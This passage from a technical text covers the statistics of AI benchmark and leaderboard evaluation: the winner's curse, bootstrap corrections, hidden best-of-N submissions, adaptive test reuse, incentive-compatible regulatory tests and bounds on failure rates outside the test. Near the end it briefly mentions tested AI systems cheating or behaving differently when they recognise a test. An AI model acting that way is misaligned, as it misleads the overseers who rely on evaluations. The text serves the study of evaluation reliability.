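If the lead is not significant, the models are already tied and the removal test adds little. If the lead is significant but removing less than about 1% of votes reverses it, the evaluator can still say that these voters preferred A. They should not claim that A is better for users in general without evidence that other users vote similarly. The 1% threshold is a convention, and a platform that suspects 3% of its votes are fraudulent should use at least 3%. Broderick and colleagues likewise recommend treating fragile results as less applicable to somewhat different populations rather than discarding them.

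A separate question is whether a few points have more influence than chance would explain. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) derives a test for this. The test uses blocks of the data to estimate how large the maximum influence would normally be, then calculates the probability of a maximum at least as large as the observed one. A positive result is a good reason to inspect those points, but the theory covers linear regression, not Bradley–Terry scores. A negative result also would not make a narrow lead safe. In the two-model example, for instance, all of A's wins have exactly the same influence.

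Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, recruiting better annotators and using prompts that separate the models more clearly. Better annotation can reduce noise, but choosing prompts that separate the models changes the estimand, because the leaderboard then measures performance on prompts that users may rarely enter. Fitting the ranking separately for different languages, subjects and groups of users is a more direct check. If A leads by a similar margin in all of them, a reversal among new voters is less likely than the worst case suggests.

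## Selection of the best result

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high, even if every vote is honest and every grade is correct, because coming first usually takes some luck. This bias is called the winner's curse.

### The size of the bias

Suppose ten entries are equally good, and each answers its own random sample of 500 questions with a standard error of 1.8 points. The largest of k independent errors is below x only if all k are, which has probability Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single standard normal error is below x. The average of the largest error, in standard errors, is therefore

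e(k) = ∫ x × k × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ is the normal density. For two entries this is 1/√π = 0.56, and for ten it is 1.54. The best of the ten scores is thus on average 1.54 × 1.8 = 2.8 points above the true score.

| Equally good entries | Average excess of the top score | In points (SE 1.8) | Coverage of the winner's "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 SE | 1.0 | 95% |
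| 10 | 1.54 SE | 2.8 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.00 SE | 3.6 | 50% |
| 100 | 2.51 SE | 4.5 | 8% |

Entries on a real benchmark answer the same questions, which reduces the bias. If the correlation between any two entries' errors is ρ, each error is the sum of a shared part with variance ρ and an individual part with variance 1 − ρ, in units of SE². An easy set of questions raises every score equally and has no influence on who wins, so the shared part still averages zero for the winner. Only the individual part is subject to selection:

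average excess = √(1 − ρ) × e(k) × SE

With ten entries, the excess falls from 2.8 points to 2.0 if ρ = 0.5 and to 0.9 if ρ = 0.9.

The bias is also smaller when the models really differ in quality. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models and 500 tasks. If the true accuracies are 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score is 1.25 points too high on average. If they are 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always wins and the bias is less than 0.01 points.

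The bias also depends on the estimand. If each entry always gives the same answers, the winner has the highest benchmark accuracy, and its score on the fixed set of questions needs no correction. The corrections below apply to generalized accuracy.

### Resampling fewer tasks

The formula requires the correlations and the true gaps between entries, which nobody knows. Xu and colleagues estimate the bias from the results with an m-out-of-N bootstrap:

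1. Draw m of the N tasks at random with replacement, keeping all entries' results on each drawn task together. The default is m = N^0.9, or 268 tasks out of 500.
2. Rank the entries on the drawn tasks.
3. Subtract the winner's score on all N tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply by √(m/N), here 0.73, because a smaller sample has more noise. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

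The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on. Keeping each task's results together preserves the correlation between entries.

Setting m = N gives the ordinary bootstrap, which fails when entries are equally good. Such entries rarely get the same score, and the bootstrap treats the accidental gap between them as real. The entry that was lucky the first time then wins too many of the resamples, and the estimated bias is too small. Adding tasks doesn't help, because the accidental gap and the resampling noise shrink at the same rate. If m is a small fraction of N, the resampling noise is much larger than the accidental gap, so the order of equally good entries varies freely across resamples. A real gap stays the same size as tasks are added, so it eventually exceeds the noise even in the smaller resamples.

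For tied entries with normally distributed errors, the procedure detects on average 1/√(1 + m/N) of the bias. This is 71% for the ordinary bootstrap, where m = N, and 81% when m = 268 and N = 500. The proof that the correction removes the leading part of the bias assumes that m/N approaches zero, but 268/500 is far from zero. In the near-tie example, the correction therefore reduced the average bias from 1.23 points to 0.22 but did not eliminate it.

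A smaller m removes more of the bias but can overcorrect when one entry is clearly better. With 41 tasks per resample, only 0.05 points of bias remained in the near-tie example. But when the true accuracies were 50% and 60%, the method subtracted about 0.8 points although there was almost no bias to correct. The default is a compromise. In simulations, its typical error was within 8% of that of the best choice unless all entries were tied.

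### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software engineering tasks from 12 GitHub repositories. In a snapshot from February 2026, its leaderboard had 173 entries, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high and adjust it to 78.3%. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

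That comparison is suggestive but does not test the individual records, because the 0.9 points apply to the leaders in 2026 and each earlier record had its own inflation. A paired comparison supports a similar conclusion more directly. The median increase was 0.8 points, or four tasks. If a new leader solves 27 tasks that the old one failed and fails 23 that the old one solved, its lead is 0.8 points with a standard error of 1.4. A typical new record is therefore weak evidence that the new entry is better than the old one. The year's total progress, however, is too large to attribute to luck, since at least seven of the increases were 0.8 points or more and the record therefore rose by at least 5.6 points.

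Xu and colleagues publish the corrections together with rank intervals in a report they call RULER. An entry's rank interval contains at least 80% of its positions across the resamples. Both leaders' intervals run from first to sixth. Entries belong to the same tier if their intervals share at least one rank, which puts 13 entries in the top tier. Raising the percentage to 95% increases the top tier to 24 entries.

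Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from about 0.1 to 3.9 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. The largest correction was for a LiveBench test of instruction following with 81 entries and only 50 tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, chose the leader on one half, and measured its score on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the leader's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points. After the correction, the average error was 0.73 points. In a separate simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores, the bias fell from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. The correction reduces the average effect of luck but does not show whether a particular winner was lucky.

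The split test can miss leakage or tuning of a model to the benchmark, because either one raises scores on both halves, and the halves can agree while both are too high. The method also assumes that tasks are independent. In a comparison of sampling schemes, treating tasks from the same repository as clusters hardly changed the correction for SWE-bench Verified (1.16 points instead of 1.12), although other benchmarks could be more sensitive. Both figures are higher than the main estimate of 0.9, so the precision of that estimate is limited. Xu and colleagues also use each entry's recorded answers, so they do not include the variation from running the entry again.

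### Best-of-N submission

The bootstrap also assumes that the leaderboard shows every entry that competed. A developer can test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found 27 private versions from Meta on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4, or 43 counting the vision leaderboard, and ten from Google between January and March 2025.

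Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the leaderboard. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on it. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap. They do, but the paper's point also holds, because a developer who publishes the higher of two scores is selecting on this kind of noise. With intervals of about ±21 points, the standard error is about 11, and publishing the higher of two identical copies' scores gains 0.56 × 11 ≈ 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, so they probably differ in quality.

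The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the selection and in one passage reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but in another about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrarily chosen spread between versions, and put the bias at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena. In even matches, the standard error of a score from n votes is about 347/√n Elo points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good versions would then score 2.25 standard errors too high on average, or 14 points. With 27 versions and 1,000 votes each, the best would score 22 points too high.

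Arena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which benefits users. This is partly true. If versions differ in quality with a standard deviation of τ, the best observed score exceeds the family's average by e(k) × √(τ² + SE²), and a share SE²/(τ² + SE²) of that excess is luck. When τ equals the standard error, half of the apparent gain is real, at least as measured by the preferences of Arena's voters. A competitor who tests only one version gets neither the real gain nor the gain from luck.

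Fresh votes reduce the part of the score due to luck, because the developer chose the version before anyone cast them. If Arena pools old and new votes, a bias of 11 points from 3,000 votes falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 fresh votes. Reducing it to about one point takes 27,000 fresh votes. A score based only on fresh votes would not have this bias.

The platform has since changed some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a score from private testing counts as preliminary until the released model has enough fresh votes. A developer who wants a score listed at an early release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. The platform had said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Developers may still test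 several versions and receive the results privately. Another version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same provisions. Neither version adopts Singh and colleagues' recommendation that all scores, including those of private versions, be permanently public.

### How many hidden attempts a lead survives

An outsider who doesn't know the number of private versions can still calculate how many it would take to undermine a claim. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, do this for a developer's lead over a fixed competitor. They consider the case in which luck is most likely to produce a large lead without any version being better than the competitor, which is when all k versions are exactly as good as it. If the versions' leads have a common correlation r, the chance that the largest lead exceeds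 z standard errors is

P = average over G of [ 1 − Φ( (z − √r × G)/√(1 − r) )^k ]

where G is a standard normal variable for the part that the leads share. The claim survives k attempts if P is at most 5%.

In the earlier paired comparison, model A scored 79% and model B scored 75%. A's lead of 4 points had a standard error of 1.9 points, so it was 2.1 standard errors above zero.

| Correlation between the versions' leads | Attempts that the 4-point lead survives |
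|---|---|
| Unknown | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | about 12 |
| 1 (identical results) | any number |

The first row uses the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of attempts and is valid whatever the correlation between them. Even if all scores are independent, the leads have a correlation of 0.5 because each lead is a score minus the same competitor's score.

The correlation between scores is hard to estimate. In a family of fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all questions from two benchmarks, but only 0.46 when they averaged the benchmark scores with equal weight, as the leaderboard does. Most of the pooled questions (14,042) came from MMLU, where the models' results were very similar. GSM8K has only 1,319 questions, so its score is noisier, and it contributed 91% of the variance of the average. When Yang and Chen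 treated MMLU's subjects as the random units instead of its questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. The number of attempts that a lead survives can therefore depend heavily on what the evaluator treats as random.

They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models. Only three of the leads were significant before any allowance for hidden attempts, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Hidden selection is therefore a secondary problem for most neighbouring ranks, where the lead is already within ordinary error. Among the few significant leads, one was no longer significant when three hidden versions were assumed. Another, at 3.01 standard errors on a newer edition of the leaderboard, remained significant under every adjustment shown, up to the 27 versions reported for Meta.

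A lead that survives shows that at least one of the developer's versions is better than the competitor, but that version may not be the published one. The method also requires the developer to have fixed the set of versions before seeing any scores, so it doesn't cover a developer who uses each score to decide what to try next.

### Repeated use of one test set

Using earlier scores in this way is called adaptive reuse, and it can inflate a result much faster than picking the best of several fixed attempts. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random answers to a true-or-false test with 500 questions and sees each score. The best set scores about 56%. But if the person flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all 100 sets for each question, the combined answers score about 64%, although the person would get 50% on new questions. With k submissions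 and n questions, the inflation from this attack grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n).

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence in *The Ladder* (2015). The leaderboard publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if it beats the previous best by at least that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. In the example, with a step of 5 points, only about one random submission in 80 would score above 55%, so the person would rarely learn which submissions to combine.

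The proof rests on counting. A score can improve by a full step only a limited number of times, so the leaderboard can give only a limited number of different sequences of replies, however cleverly the submitter reacts to them. With a suitable step, the published best score is, with high probability, within a distance of the order of

( log(kn)/n )^(1/3)

of the highest true accuracy among the k submissions so far. The number of submissions enters only through its logarithm, so even a rough upper limit on k is enough. The dependence on n is less favourable, since halving the error takes about eight times as many questions. The guarantee is also loose in practice. For 100 submissions and 10,000 questions, a rough calculation along the lines of the proof gives a margin of about 15 points. The bound covers the worst possible submitter, and typical errors should be much smaller.

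The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), gives the developer more feedback. The developer has a training set, and the evaluator keeps a separate holdout set secret. For each submission, the evaluator compares the scores on the two sets:

1. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which the evaluator adds random noise, the developer sees only the training score and learns almost nothing about the holdout questions.
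2. If they differ by more, the model has probably overfitted the training set. The developer then sees the holdout score with noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget.

Until the budget runs out, all the answers are within a chosen margin of the true values with high probability. The required number of holdout questions grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions and roughly with the square root of the budget. A developer can therefore check very many models, as long as few of them overfit.

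Both guarantees assume that the holdout questions are a random sample from the population of interest, that they stay secret, and that all feedback about them passes through the mechanism. If anyone can download the benchmark, a developer can privately compute exact scores as often as they like, so neither mechanism offers any protection.

### A search for optimised scores

Evidence that selection is possible does not show how much it has inflated published results. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of optimised or selectively reported scores and found none that were statistically significant. Their model gives each AI system a single capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, much like item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of questions.

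For this test, Ho and colleagues divided benchmarks from 2024 or later into two groups. The first contained nine benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had publicly reported a result, and the second contained ten on which none had. If developers tune their models to the benchmarks they report, or report only their good results, estimated capabilities should be higher on the first group. They were higher by 0.12 units, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues then compared this difference with the differences produced by random divisions of the benchmarks. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark fixed the scale, and averaged 0.22.

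A test with so few benchmarks can detect only a large effect. If differences between random groups are roughly normal, an average p-value of 0.22 for a difference of 0.12 implies a standard deviation of about 0.10 to 0.16 units. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference would have to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, which is six to eight months of progress at the paper's average rate of 0.55 units a year. The result is therefore evidence against very large inflation on the reported benchmarks, but the test would probably have missed inflation worth three months of progress.

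The test can detect only tuning that helps some systems more than others. If tuning raised every system's capability on the reported benchmarks by the same amount, the fitted model would rate those benchmarks as easier, and the gain would not show up as inflation. The researchers also deliberately left out systems heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many agent programs built for SWE-bench Verified. This was sensible for estimating general capability, but it removed some of the systems most likely to show inflation. And since the difference is an average over many systems, a large effect for one developer could go undetected.

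### Bounding the number of attempts

All the corrections for selection depend on the number of attempts, k. The m-out-of-N bootstrap needs the results of every entry, the sensitivity curve supports a conclusion only for an assumed number of versions, and the Ladder's guarantee depends on k. When only the best score is public, an evaluator who has an upper limit on k can still use the Bonferroni correction to calculate a lower limit for the published version's true accuracy. The correction subtracts enough standard errors from the best score to keep the total risk of error at most 5%, whatever the correlation between attempts.

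| At most this many attempts | Standard errors to subtract | Lower limit for a published 79% (SE 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 76.0% |
| 10 | 2.58 | 74.4% |
| 100 | 3.29 | 73.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 72.0% |

The limit falls slowly as the assumed maximum number of attempts rises. An evaluator who allows for 1,000 attempts when there were 100 gets a limit about one point lower. But the maximum must cover everything the developer could have chosen between, including prompts, settings and training checkpoints. The calculation also assumes a fixed set of attempts, so it does not cover versions that the developer built in response to earlier scores on the same questions.

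A platform that runs the tests itself can count private submissions, as Arena could. When developers run a benchmark on their own computers, the count has to come from a plan registered before testing or from the developer, who has a reason to understate it. Without a credible upper limit on the number of attempts, the published score and its standard error are not enough to determine how much to subtract for selection.

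## Test rules for developers who choose what to submit

Developers choose which scores to publish, and they also choose whether to take a test at all. Suppose a regulator approves AI products that pass a test with a 5% false-approval rate, meaning that a product below the required standard passes 5% of the time. The test costs the developer $1 million and approval is worth $50 million. A developer who knows that its product is below standard gains, on average,

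0.05 × 50 − 1 = $1.5 million

by taking the test. Entry stops paying only when the false-approval rate is at or below 1/50 = 2%.

A 5% test limits the share of ineffective products that pass, but the share of approved products that are ineffective also depends on which products developers submit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, where the test passes 5% of the ineffective drugs and 80% of the effective ones. If every company submits its drug, 2,000 ineffective drugs yield 100 approvals and 100 effective drugs yield 80, so 56% of the approved drugs are ineffective.

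Aleksey Tetenov proposed the break-even rule, cost divided by reward, in 2016. In the $50 million example, a 2% test removes the incentive to submit a product that is known to fail. It also rejects more good products than a 5% test does. If the test statistic is normally distributed and the 5% test passes 80% of good products, the 2% test passes 67%.

### Statistical contracts and e-values

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls a test incentive-compatible if it discourages people who know that their product doesn't work from running a trial. Bates and colleagues design such tests as contracts between a principal (the regulator) and an agent (the developer):

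1. The regulator publishes a menu of payment rules. Each rule f sets the most that the developer may earn for every possible test result.
2. The developer, who knows the product's quality, picks a rule or declines.
3. A developer who accepts pays the cost C and runs the test.
4. The result Z gives the developer a licence to earn up to f(Z).

Developers cannot profit on average from submitting failing products if the expected payment f(Z) is at most the cost C for every such product. In that case, f(Z)/C is an e-value, a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis that the product fails the standard. A contract therefore deters developers from submitting failing products exactly when each of its payment rules is C times an e-value. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, because a failing product has at most a 1-in-50 chance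 of an e-value of 50 or more.

Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and a developer claims 80%. The e-value starts at 1. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.8/0.7 and each wrong answer by 0.2/0.3. If the true accuracy is 70%, the average multiplier is 0.7 × (0.8/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.2/0.3) = 1, so the expected e-value stays at 1 if the questions are independent.

| Right answers out of 100 | E-value | Licence for a $1 million test |
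|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.06 | $0.06 million |
| 75 | 0.89 | $0.89 million |
| 80 | 13 | $13 million |
| 85 | 194 | $194 million, more than approval is worth |

The 2% pass/fail test is also such a contract. A product at the limit gets an e-value of 50 with probability 2% and 0 otherwise, so its expected e-value is 1.

Bates and colleagues prove that these contracts give a regulator the best worst-case result when it doesn't know how many developers have failing products. If nearly all developers do, any contract that lets them profit from failing products does more harm than good. The paper also shows that a developer free to choose any valid e-value will choose an all-or-nothing test with a false-approval rate of C divided by the value of approval, so the regulator doesn't need to know that value. However, the regulator must be able to cap what developers earn, which the US Food and Drug Administration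 (FDA) does not do and a public leaderboard cannot do.

### Developers who are unsure

Few developers know for certain that their product fails. At the 2% level, a developer who is 99% sure of failing still gains about $0.3 million on average, because the remaining 1% chance of a good product is valuable. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, use the decision to enter as evidence about the developer's private odds. For a false-approval rate α and a reward R, they show that the share of approvals that go to failing products is at most

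α(R − C) / ((1 − α)C)

if developers maximise their average profit. The table applies this to the $50 million example.

| False-approval rate | Upper limit on failing products' share of approvals | Good products that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 80% |
| 2% | 100% | 67% |
| 1% | 49% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 27% |

To keep failing products to no more than 5% of approvals, whatever developers believe, the test therefore needs a significance level of about 0.1%. It would then need about 2.5 times as many questions to get back to passing 80% of good products.

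Shi and colleagues extend the bound to risk-averse developers. Suppose a developer with a failing product values money on a logarithmic scale. With $2 million it would decline the 5% test, since failing would cost half its wealth, but with $100 million it would enter. A contract that deters developers who care only about average profit also deters risk-averse ones, although it may also deter some developers with good products. These results don't cover developers who seek risk, such as a start-up near bankruptcy.

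### Menus of tests

A regulator can get developers to reveal their confidence by offering a choice of tests. Suppose approval is worth $50 million, and the developer can pay $1 million for a test at the 0.5% level or $10 million for one at the 5% level.

| Developer's confidence that the product is good | Average gain, 0.5% test | Average gain, 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $15.3 million | $18.8 million |
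| 20% | $3.8 million | 0 |
| 0% | −$0.8 million | −$7.5 million |

Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, prove that a regulator can always design a menu from which each developer picks the test the regulator would have chosen if it knew how likely the developer's product was to be good. A confident developer buys a lenient test, a doubtful one takes a strict test, and one that knows its product is bad stays out. The menu's extra financial cost over a single contract can be close to zero. But the regulator must control the price, the reward and the pass mark, and know how often good products pass at each mark.

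Getting honest claims about performance is harder. In the accuracy example, a developer whose true accuracy is 80% gets an average multiplier of 1.05 per question by claiming 80%, but 1.14 by claiming 100%. If the licence has no cap, a developer who cares only about average profit would therefore claim 100%, although one wrong answer would reduce the licence to zero. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, shows that the same happens with normally distributed data, and that a developer can profit from a worthless product by understating the noise. If the developer claims an average effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, but the true values are 0 and 1.3, the expected e-value is 1.41 instead of 1. Ramdas constructs contracts that stay valid at any noise level and make the true average effect the most profitable claim.

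### Drug approvals

Bates and colleagues calculated what a company would gain on average by testing a drug it knows to be a placebo, assuming trials cost $50 million.

| Approval rule | Chance of approving a placebo | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
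| One trial with a stricter cut-off | 0.5% | −$45 million | about 0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The usual two-trial rule deters companies from submitting placebos, except among the most profitable drugs. The loosest rule fails to deter them when the drug would be worth $10 billion. The assumed trial cost of $50 million is deliberately low, because a company submitting a placebo would prefer a cheap trial. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers who refuse to pay for a weak drug, all of which would make submitting a placebo less attractive.

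A test can also be too strict. In the model of Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, companies choose the size of their trials, and missing a good product also counts as an error. At a critical p-value threshold, a company whose product is exactly as good as the existing alternative breaks even. Below this threshold, no company with a worse product seeks approval, so making the test stricter prevents no more false approvals and only loses good products. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one, but it can be higher if missing good products is harmful enough.

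Hossain and colleagues use public figures on costs and revenues to conclude that the usual 0.05 threshold is about right for drugs with median revenue. For a cancer drug with $5 billion in revenue, the critical threshold is between 0.1 and 0.2. The comparison only weakly supports the model, because it uses no data on which companies entered or whose drugs worked. It also treats approval as one test at the 5% level, whereas Bates and colleagues put a placebo's chance of approval under the two-trial rule at 0.0625%, which is 80 times lower.

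### Experiments that can stop early

A developer who can check the results after every question and stop when they look good will pass an ordinary test too often. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, solve this with e-processes. An e-process is a running e-value whose expected value is at most 1 for a failing product, whatever stopping rule the developer uses. The e-value in the accuracy example becomes an e-process if the evaluator updates it after each question.

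A failing product's chance of ever reaching an e-value of a is at most 1/a. The regulator can therefore pay at several e-value milestones, as long as the payments, each divided by its milestone, add up to at most the entry fee C. For a $1 million test, it could pay $5 million when the e-value first reaches 10 and another $50 million when it reaches 100. For a failing product, each payment costs the regulator at most $0.5 million on average. A model with 80% accuracy would reach the milestones after about 90 and 180 questions on average. The contract charges a single entry fee, so it does not cover developers who pay for each further round.

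### Which AI rules incentives can enforce

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which requirements can be enforced perfectly through payments, so that every non-compliant provider stays out and every compliant one enters. They describe each provider by its evidence distribution, which gives the probability of each possible test result. Perfect enforcement is possible if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A convex set contains every random mixture of its members, and a closed set includes its boundary.

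Convexity matters because the average payment to a mixture of models is the average of the payments to its parts. Suppose a rule requires more than 60% accuracy in both medicine and law. Model A gets 90% in medicine and 40% in law, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider who sends each question to A or B with equal probability gets 65% in both subjects and complies. But if neither A nor B can recover the entry fee on average, the mixture can't either, even though it complies.

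A minimum average score is enforceable because a mixture of models that score below the minimum also scores below it. Rules about the worst-performing group usually aren't enforceable, and neither are checklists that require a provider to pass every item. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues suggest either banning all mixtures of non-compliant distributions too, which excludes some compliant providers, or replacing the worst-group score with a weighted average.

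The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because it concerns payments based on a single draw of evidence. With 500 questions per subject, a regulator could require an observed score of at least 64.5% in each. A model with 60% accuracy or less in either subject would pass at most about 2% of the time. Models A and B would almost never pass, but the mixture would pass about 35% of the time, which is easily enough to justify a $1 million test. Providers whose models are only slightly above 60% accuracy in both subjects would still not submit them, but adding questions would reduce this problem.

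One experiment used three prohibited distributions over three outcomes. A provider who mixed them equally got a profitable licence from a regulator that tested against each distribution separately, but not from a regulator that tested against all their mixtures. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the rule. In the medicine and law example, users of the mixture would really get 65% accuracy in both subjects.

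Another experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water, so a classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The entry fee was 15 and the largest licence was 250. After 300 initial samples, a model trained to do well on its worst group reached the maximum licence, while an ordinary model never recovered its fee. However, the regulator had built the prohibited set by mixing that same ordinary model with random guesses, so the experiment doesn't show that the contract would deter developers from submitting a different model that relies on backgrounds.

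### When selected data help

A developer who enters may still choose which data to submit. In *Strategic Sample Selection* (Econometrica, 2021), Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compare the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of results chosen at random. An evaluator who knows about the selection can be better or worse off with the highest results, depending on the distribution of the noise.

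The earlier case used the best of ten scores, each from a separate random set of 500 questions and with a standard error of 1.8 points. An evaluator who knows about the ten attempts can subtract the average bias this selection causes.

| Distribution of errors | Average bias of the best of ten | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Exponential (sharp lower limit, long upper tail) | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |

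With normal errors, the corrected best score is more precise than one random score because large errors are so rare that the highest of ten tends to fall in a narrow range. With exponential errors, the highest of ten varies more than a single error, so selection makes the evaluator's estimate less precise. In both cases, the average of all ten scores would be more precise than either, with a standard error of about 0.6 points.

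### Silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument in 1981 which implies that developers will disclose even poor results. Suppose every developer has a verified score, and the scores are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If nobody published, buyers would assume the average of 75%, so developers with higher scores would publish. Buyers would then assume 62.5% for the developers who hadn't published, and those above 62.5% would publish too. This continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has no reason to publish.

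The argument fails when buyers don't know which developers have a score, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose only half of the developers took the test, and the rest cannot prove that they didn't. A silent developer may then have no score to report, so buyers judge silence less harshly. Tested developers disclose only scores above the average quality of all silent developers, which is about 71%. The 41% of tested developers below that cut-off stay silent. Even if 90% of developers had taken the test, the cut-off would be 62% and about a quarter of those tested would hide their scores.

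AI developers can run many benchmarks privately, so readers seldom know whether a missing score means a bad result or a test that nobody ran. If developers publicly registered each test before running it, a missing score for a registered test would be evidence of a bad result. This works only if developers cannot run the same test without registering it.

### What the rules assume

The 2% rule requires the regulator to know the costs and the stakes. Only the cost of taking the test deters entry, since the developer has already paid to build the product. AI tests can be cheap, and if the test cost $10,000 instead of $1 million, the break-even rate would fall from 2% to 0.02%. A $1 million entry fee would raise the rate back to about 2% but could exclude small developers with good products.

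The developer must also pay the fee for every attempt. A developer who pays $1 million for each new test of a failing product breaks even on average, however often it tries. If it pays once, runs ten independent tests privately at negligible cost and submits the best result, its chance of approval rises from 2% to 18% and its average gain rises from zero to about $8 million.

In the earlier example of 500 questions about 100 passages, clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.48. If the error model ignores clustering, a test designed for a 2% false-approval rate has a rate of about 8%, so a developer gains more than $3 million on average by submitting a failing product. The mistake does more harm when developers choose what to submit, because it gives them a reason to submit failing products.

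All these contracts depend on developers not fabricating data. Ramdas assumes a verifiable experiment and calls strategic manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle". Shi and colleagues limit their menus to cases where developers preregister experiments or someone else verifies the data. The developer must also not tune the product to the test afterwards, or the calculated false-approval rate would no longer apply. If tuning gave a failing product a 50% chance of passing, the $1 million test would be worth $24 million to its developer.

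## When the tested system or its developer shapes the answers

A score can be accurate for the test but wrong for real use if the developer tunes the product to the test, the training data contains the questions, the system cheats, or the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help with any of these problems, but an inequality limits how much the failure rate can differ between the test and real use.

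### The total variation bound

Assume that a system's chance of failing depends only on what it sees, including its instructions, files and the results of its tool calls. Write f(x) for its chance of failing on input x, P(x) for the share of test inputs that are x, and Q(x) for the share in use. Then

failure rate in use − failure rate in test = sum over x of (Q(x) − P(x)) × f(x)

Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest if the system always fails on inputs that are more common in use and never fails on the others. That maximum is the total variation distance between the two kinds of input:

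d = ½ × sum over x of |Q(x) − P(x)|

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, equivalently defines the distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no input can occur in both.

Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent safety tests without a failure. A system with a failure rate of 0.3% would pass them all 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate in tests is about 0.3%. If d is 0.2, the failure rate in use could still be about 20.3%. A million tests without a failure would lower this upper limit on the rate in use only to 20.0%.

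The worst case requires some inputs in use to be almost absent from the tests. If coding makes up 40% of the tests and 60% of use, and writing makes up the rest, d is also 0.2. But if each category has the same mix of requests in the tests and in use, no input is more than 1.5 times as common in use as in the tests, and the limit on the failure rate is 1.5 × 0.3% = 0.45%. An evaluator who can defend a limit on this ratio (the Λ used earlier for a different mix of tasks) therefore learns far more from a clean result than one who knows only d.

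The bound can also be too pessimistic. Two sets of arithmetic problems that use different names are at distance 1, although a system probably fails about equally often on both. For the same reason, P has to describe the population the tests came from. A fixed list of 1,000 questions would almost never recur in use.

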